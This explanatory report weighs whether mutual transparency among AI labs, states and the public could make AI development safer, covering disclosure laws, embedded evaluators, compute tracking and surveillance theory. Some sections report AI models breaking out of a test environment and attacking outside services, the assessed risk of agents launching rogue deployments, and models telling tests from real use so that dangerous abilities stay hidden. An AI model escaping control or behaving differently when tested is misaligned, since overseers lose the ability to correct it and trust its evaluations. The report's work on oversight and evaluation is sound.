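# Could mutual transparency between AI labs, states and publics make AI development safer?

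## What does mutual transparency mean in AI development?

Mutual transparency in AI development is an arrangement in which labs, states and the public can all see what the others are doing that affects safety. Labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. The states are those that host these companies and might regulate them. This arrangement differs from most familiar oversight, which runs one way, as when an inspector examines a factory but the people who work there can't examine the inspector.

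The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only in-house. In July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (research that AI systems carry out) through international coordination. Such coordination would be hard without transparency between states, because a government is unlikely to agree to slow down if it can't see whether its rivals are slowing down too.

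### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that represent those strengths are the model's **weights**. During training, the network works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve the network's performance. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

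Most of this happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the raw model in post-training by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the answers they want and penalising the ones they don't. They add other software, such as filters and web access, and deploy the resulting system to customers or only to their own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

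**Compute** is the computing power all this needs, mostly from those same chips in data centres. **Inference** means running a trained model to answer requests. It uses more compute than it used to because developers now train models to reason at length before answering. A busy data centre alone is therefore not evidence that anyone is training a new model.

Labs guard both their weights and their **algorithmic secrets**, the unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same compute, such as a network design that learns more from less data. Weights are very large files, so a thief has to get a lot of data out of the building, whereas a researcher can carry a method out in their head. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, considers it extremely difficult to keep methods secret, as it explains in its *AI 2040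 transparency plan*. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report for the claim that, without government help, companies may also be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

A model's abilities can also leak through its outputs, even if its weights are secure. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the student picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. So even a lab that publishes nothing lets others copy some of its model's abilities when it sells access.

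A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence consists of tests before release, for example, the argument assumes that the model will not gain new abilities afterwards. An outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot find weak assumptions like this one.

### Words for watching

English took *surveillance* from the French *surveiller*, "to watch over", and Merriam-Webster's *Keeping Watch on 'Surveil'* dates the earliest evidence of the word to the French Revolution. Timpson's *The very French history of the word 'surveillance'* recounts that France's first Comité de Surveillance began watching suspicious strangers in 1792 and later recommended suspects for arrest. The word still implies that the watchers have more power than the people they watch.

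Steve Mann, a University of Toronto engineer who builds wearable computers, coined *sousveillance* by replacing the *sur* ("over") in *surveillance* with *sous* ("under"). The word describes ordinary people watching or recording the powerful. The best-known example in *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) is George Holliday, the Los Angeles resident who videotaped police officers beating Rodney King.

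The meaning of "sousveillance" has since become less clear. Mann (2009) preferred to define it as any recording of an activity by a participant in it, which would include a lab employee keeping notes on a training run. Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, complains that nobody has defined either term rigorously. For AI, the older sense is more useful because it keeps attention on power.

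*Coveillance* is peers watching each other. Mann and colleagues used the term for one citizen watching another, but they also allowed for a "high-level" version in which one large corporation monitors another. *Equiveillance* is a balance between surveillance (watching from above) and sousveillance (watching from below), which Mann compares to the scales of justice.

Mutual watching can be far from balanced. Bakir (2015), in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage*, studied the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. In Bakir's account, citizens often watch themselves and one another, but they do so through companies' services, and the data then flows to the state, which sees far more than anyone else. Any scheme described as mutual has to address this possibility.

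### Who might see whom

In AI development, at least five pairs of parties might monitor each other. Monitoring between labs or between states is coveillance. When a state monitors a lab, that is surveillance, though an unusual case, because the lab usually understands what is being monitored much better than the officials do. When the public monitors a lab, or the state's own dealings with AI, that is sousveillance.

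Suppose two states have agreed that no lab will train a model above a certain size. A lab in one of them then trains a much larger model on chips it had declared were serving customers.

If engineers at a rival lab could read the logs, they would probably understand the run fastest. They could work out the model's size and what was new about the method, and report what they found. The AI Futures Project expects labs to have good reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but it also expects all labs to be biased against rules that bind the whole industry. The rival could also copy the method.

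The other state would first want to know whether the agreement still held. If it had inspectors in the data centre, they could establish that chips declared for inference were being used for training. The state could then protest, demand a halt, or start its own training run. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on spies and hackers, or trust the first state.

The lab's own government has the most direct powers, since it can pass laws that let it demand records and order the company to stop. But it may lack independent advice. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that where secrecy keeps everyone else out, the only technical experts with current knowledge work for the company the officials are trying to regulate.

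Members of the public with access to the logs could publish their own analyses, go to court or press their representatives. They would also need to see what the state did. Officials may have known about the run and allowed it, or even asked for it, and people who could see inside the lab but not the ministry would have trouble telling. The state may also want information about the public, because a search for hidden training runs can lead to questions about what customers are using large amounts of compute for.

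### Seeing, checking and acting

People discussing openness tend to conflate transparency, verification and accountability. *Transparency* means that outsiders can see facts. *Verification* means that they can check whether a party is keeping an agreement without taking its word. *Accountability* means that someone can act on what is revealed. A proposal may provide one without the others.

A lab that publishes a list of its training runs provides some transparency, but readers cannot tell whether the list is complete, because the lab would leave off any run it wanted to hide. Verification, by contrast, can work with very little openness. One option the AI Futures Project considers is a ban on compute-intensive AI research, which states could enforce through compute declarations and physical inspections. Inspectors would check that the chips were not being used for forbidden research, without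 needing to see anyone's algorithms.

Accountability is the part of mutual transparency that people forget. George Holliday's video of police beating Rodney King caused an uproar and led to the officers' trial, but the first trial ended without a conviction. Bakir's adaptation of Mann's idea of equiveillance to intelligence agencies accordingly requires wider society both to scrutinize the agencies and to act.

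A plan for AI can have the same gap. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, in which models keep learning while in use. Because research is open, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The discovery could be worth a lot of money, but it could also invalidate safety cases that rely on testing a model before release. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no procedure in the plan for settling this kind of dispute between the governments. If that is right, the plan lets everyone see the breakthrough without establishing who should rule on it.

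### The range of proposals

The table lists ideas for opening up AI development, from the least open to the most. At the least open end, companies publish information themselves. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for example, recommends that frontier companies share information about how far they have automated their own research. At the most open end, the science-fiction writer David Brin pictures a society in which citizens can watch the authorities as readily as the authorities watch them.

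| Proposal | Who gets to look | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | Anyone | What a company publishes about its models, tests and research |
| Embedded assessors | A few outside evaluators | A company's work from the inside, with access close to that of an employee |
| Compute monitoring | States and their inspectors | Where AI chips are and what kind of work they are doing |
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly all frontier AI research, but not model weights |
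| A wholly transparent society | Everyone | Nearly everything that people, companies and governments do |

### The dangers on each side

Supporters of openness mainly want to reduce two dangers. The first is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Outsiders might catch flaws in a safety case that a hurried lab had convinced itself was sound. They might also catch problems that standard tests miss. Such misses are a growing worry because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may not show a dangerous ability until after release.

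The second is concentration of power. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that because AI systems can be copied, whoever controls the best ones will generally soon control a very large number of them. A company or government that got far enough ahead in secret could be too powerful to challenge by the time anyone else found out.

Openness may also spread dangerous knowledge. If a lab publishes a method so that critics can examine it, a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from those entitled to monitor it, can use the method too. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen under its own preferred scheme and considers it the scheme's main drawback. The spread of better methods could also give more people access to models that help with weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological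 or chemical weapons. A group training its own model in secret would be under no pressure to add such safeguards.

The other risk is that the monitoring itself could be abused. After the Snowden leaks, a European Parliament committee warned that infrastructure for mass data collection "could be misused in cases of change of political regime" (quoted in Bakir). A system that can find a hidden training run needs records of where the chips are, and perhaps of who is using them and for what. A later government could use those records against its critics.

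## What can outsiders see inside AI companies now?

Outsiders mostly see what AI companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including about training data, compute and how people use their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

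The fall in scores probably overstates the change, because the 2025 edition asked for new kinds of information and scored several companies for the first time. A high score also doesn't mean that outsiders can judge how dangerous a company's work is. IBM ranked as the most open company in the index, but its models are well short of the frontier, so its secrets matter less for safety. To learn about the frontier labs, outsiders depend on disclosure laws, access that evaluators negotiate, and what they can find out without asking the labs.

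### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to a California State Senate press release, these incidents include loss of control of a model.

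The law is weaker on models that a company uses only in-house. A draft of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for these models, which no major developer was doing at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law instead requires companies to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to read them. In the documents they publish, companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

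Nobody outside the company has to check any of this. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will therefore catch only fairly egregious violations. The law sets no minimum standard of safety either. A company could say it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

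ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act because the version the legislature passed required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, again with redactions, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

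In the European Union, regulators see much more than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. Signatories that develop the most powerful models send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with the evidence that its risks are acceptable. They also report serious incidents to the office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where this helps to assess or reduce risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The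 Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest American state bills had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. This limits how much the state laws can reveal. They mainly stop companies from quietly ending disclosures that many were already making.

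### Auditors by the end of the year

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

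Congress has been considering firmer requirements since the summer. Under a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, licensed private organisations would have audited large frontier developers twice a year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the scheme, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In exchange, states would have been barred from enforcing their own laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

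Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators would have a clear advantage over today's because a company could not choose them or end the arrangement.

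### METR's questionnaires

The most ambitious attempt so far to compare risks inside several labs was voluntary. In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could publish. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

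METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

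The process was cumbersome. METR's staff had to decide what argument about risk they wanted to make, then write questions that were obviously relevant to it. For example, they could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. They could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed something nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of one METR researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and new considerations emerged as soon as more people could.

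METR disclosed the concessions it had made. Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR stands by its findings, and these concessions give me no reason to doubt the central one, but they make the report a poor guide to which lab is the most careless.

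### Working inside the company

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with near-employee access, are meant to learn more than the questionnaire can show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal these risks.

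Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote after an incident that seemed to prove the point. IFP recounts that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on October 15. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

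*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the terms. Six METR employees signed an enforceable contract and received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models, though it can approve access to the architecture if a risk assessment needs it. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

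When METR's team writes a report, Anthropic can't block it but can demand the removal of information in categories agreed beforehand, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified. Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what they see, and they need its approval to publish.

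OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

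| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI rules on requests for more |
| What the company may redact | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
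| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Editorial control, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Under its terms, the public also won't see any results about the internal models that Apollo argues pose some of the most serious risks. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge, and considers Goodfire's role close to contract work.

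These terms reflect a dispute about who controls the results. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch could make staff more guarded with the evaluators, a problem that a later section discusses.

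Another difficulty is who pays the evaluators. METR and Transluce refuse or avoid payment from the companies they assess in this way, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Neither exists yet. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but bank examiners work for the state, and banks don't negotiate what examiners may see.

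### What the redactions hid

METR's recent work on Anthropic gives some idea of how much inside access matters. On October 20 it published a review of part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers worked under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but Akinai reports that they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

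The reviewers had also read the unredacted report, which included examples of worrying model behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. Because of these examples, METR rated two routes to sabotage of safety research as more likely, and the monitoring as weaker, than it would have from the public version alone. METR recommended that Anthropic release four of the withheld items.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. The company's public risk report in August said the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement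 was true, but a reader would have guessed a lower number.

We know about the 1.97 figure because METR published a fuller study in November. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

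I conclude from these episodes that inside access works, because METR found the private record less reassuring than the public one and was able to say so publicly. But readers still have to trust METR, because they can't examine the evidence themselves. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would help. Publishing nearly all research, a proposal discussed later in this report, would remove that problem but give away the methods.

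### Finding out without permission

Outsiders can also learn things that a company has not agreed to show them. Employees are best placed to reveal a hidden problem, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover employees in other roles or disclosures to the press. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

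The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. American federal law has no equivalent for AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the Great American AI Act draft would have protected whistleblowers across the whole industry. IFP also recommends that Congress pass such protections.

Buildings are harder to hide than methods. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, building and environmental permits, and company announcements. Chips give off heat in proportion to the electricity they use, so analysts can estimate a data centre's power supply by counting the cooling units on and around the building and estimating how much heat those units can remove. They can check the result against permits for generators and substations. They can then estimate computing capacity from the power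 supply and the type of chip the company is likely to be using. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch estimated that Colossus 2, xAI's site near Memphis, had 946 megawatts of power for computing, the most of any AI data centre then operating.

The public can learn from this roughly how much compute a company has at a known site, but not what the chips are doing. This method is much less useful against someone who is trying to hide, which the section on monitoring compute covers.

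### Has disclosure changed anything?

The clearest success I know of came from a leak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI announced that it would not take anyone's equity and began releasing former employees from the promise. The facts were simple and embarrassing, and the company could easily fix the problem.

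Aerial photography had a more mixed result in Memphis, where outside scrutiny affected what xAI did but some of the activity moved elsewhere. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published images showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's first data centre there, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The county later granted that permit. For its second site, xAI put turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

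There is less evidence about safety practices. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It then expected the company to amend the public version, and issued an updated review that anticipated the changes. This suggests that outside review can improve a company's published argument, but it is weaker evidence about how the company trains or guards its models.

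The *Frontier Risk Report* warned in May 2026 that agents inside the four companies, including OpenAI, could plausibly start small rogue deployments. OpenAI's models broke out in July. OpenAI may have tightened its controls in response to the report, and the incident might otherwise have been worse. But a public warning from an evaluator with unusual access did not prevent something very like what it described. The pledges to embed evaluators came only in September, after the incident, so I suspect the incident did more than the report to bring them about.

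Companies can also become less open. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic later gave the institute access to a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes tests of it. Both decisions were voluntary, because Britain has no law requiring companies to submit models for testing.

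## Would danger fall if everyone could watch everyone?

Evaluators, regulators and leakers each show outsiders one part of what AI companies do. The most radical proposals would let everyone watch everyone. People who take this idea seriously usually fear that some future technology will make civilisation too easy to destroy.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and nobody can undo an invention once it has been made.

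Nuclear weapons show what Bostrom means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Even if they had tried to keep the method secret, others would soon have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass, so sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

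Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

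Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could bring about disaster under these conditions.

| Bostrom's example | How the disaster happens | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people use a cheap weapon of mass destruction | Often, if someone can step in quickly |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Probably not, because the states themselves are the danger |
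| Worse global warming | A great many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Seldom needed, because authorities can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet | Hardly, because nobody involved means any harm |

The argument for watching everyone depends mainly on "easy nukes", technologies that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Persuading most would-be destroyers to give up would not be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would need one destroyer or thousands to cause disaster. Halving helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. That gap covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10% of the possible range if the number needed could fall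 anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely.

Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

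False alarms would be a serious problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the AI wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million, or about a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

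### What Bostrom recommends

Some readers thought Bostrom was proposing the Panopticon. Futurism's *Big Brother* reported that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". In an Effective Altruism Forum debate about the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author argued that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance, at least if the urn contains black balls such as easy nukes.

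Bostrom claims more narrowly that civilisation would need ubiquitous surveillance to have a *general* ability to survive such inventions, and effective global governance to handle dangers that come from states. He counts this as a reason to build both, and the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against building them, and acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and make people more guarded, and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace.

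Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism" for anyone who later wanted to switch it on. He suggests starting with much smaller steps, such as tracking key laboratory materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain labs and improving whistleblower systems.

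### Letting the public watch back

In Bostrom's Panopticon, AI and human overseers monitor the officials, but ordinary people can't. He mentions a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. Citizens would then have a say in whom the police pursue, but they still couldn't watch the police.

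David Brin would let people watch those who watch them. His late-1990s book *The Transparent Society* argues that freedom is safest when citizens know enough to hold one another to account. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* calls this reciprocal accountability and credits it with the success of markets, science and democracy. He thinks it can even protect privacy. In an open restaurant, diners who lean over to eavesdrop get caught, and people think worse of them for it than of anything they might overhear. If the owner put up paper screens, snoopers could listen from behind them unseen.

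Brin has applied the idea to what he calls "small kills all" dangers, which are like Bostrom's. Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a summary of one of Brin's talks, says some Chinese intellectuals see this danger as a reason for central control. Brin replies that centrally controlled societies are stable but "stupid", because most error-correction happens between equals rather than from the top down. He admits openness could let a majority oppress a minority. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than almost anything else.

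Mark Walker (2012), in *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*, starts from the same fear of extinction but tries to limit what the watchers see. He imagines microscopic sensors everywhere, with technology that hides private details irrelevant to security, and suggests that people would accept the sensors more readily if they knew this. But someone would have to decide which details were irrelevant, and Walker's masking gives ordinary people no way to watch whoever decides.

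Another work called *The Transparent Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, combines Bostrom's fear with Brin's remedy. In its hypothetical example, biotechnology workers can all see one another. They could notice if a colleague read about a way to make a species-ending virus, seemed unusually moody or went to the lab at 3 a.m. to try it. The workers could stop the threat even if every government failed to recognise it.

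This scheme conflicts with Brin's remedy for majority oppression. It needs people to notice what a colleague reads and how their moods change, while Brin wants a culture that treats people who watch others this way as bullies. A society might manage to make an exception for laboratories, but it would then be choosing to watch a dangerous workplace closely and leave most of life alone.

The essay's author wants society to settle three doubts before trying any of this. A transparent society might enforce a new orthodoxy so thoroughly that nobody could challenge it. It might also lose a war to a secretive enemy. The author hopes that greater trust and wealth would make up for the lost secrecy, and suggests testing this with wargames. Many laws may be tolerable only because police enforce them selectively, so perfect detection would require rewriting them.

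### Filming the shopkeepers

Mann and colleagues tested watching from below in 2001 with five street performances in a shopping district of a large English-Canadian city. In one, the performer used a portable projector to cast live pictures of passers-by onto the pavement, along with a web address ending in ".com". People assumed it was advertising and rarely objected.

Shop staff were less welcoming. They often objected to another performance, in which the wearer had a camera on his head that flashed and clicked every 19 seconds while the projector displayed a message that cameras reduce crime. But they usually relented if he said he couldn't remove the device, or spoke into a headset to an imaginary boss who required the pictures. The team also used hidden cameras to ask staff about the dark domes on their ceilings. One said they were temperature sensors, and a record-store owner said they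 were light fittings. Performers later returned wearing screens that played such recordings back to staff.

The shops with the most cameras objected most to being watched. Mann and colleagues take this as a sign that organisations which watch others dislike the same treatment. But the strictest places included casinos and jewellery stores, which have more reason to fear robbers studying their layout. The performers wanted to provoke a reaction, and the paper describes incidents rather than counting them, so we can't tell from it how much each explanation matters.

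Staff gave way when the imaginary boss made filming look like another organisation's decision, after refusing to let an individual film by choice. An inspector with legal powers might therefore get into places where a curious citizen can't. But the staff had no way to hold that other organisation to account either. Mann and colleagues worry that universal watching could serve those who already have power.

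### Is information worth more to the powerful?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure fails when one side has much more power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list, but seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power.

Schneier compares existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. Suppose a citizen's exponent is 1 and a police force's is 2. Ten facts are then worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the police. If each side learns ten more, the values become 20 and 400, so learning the same amount has widened the gap between them from 90 to 380.

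He therefore favours forcing openness on governments, which narrows the gap in power between them and ordinary people, but not on ordinary people, which widens it. He wants cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. His best example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

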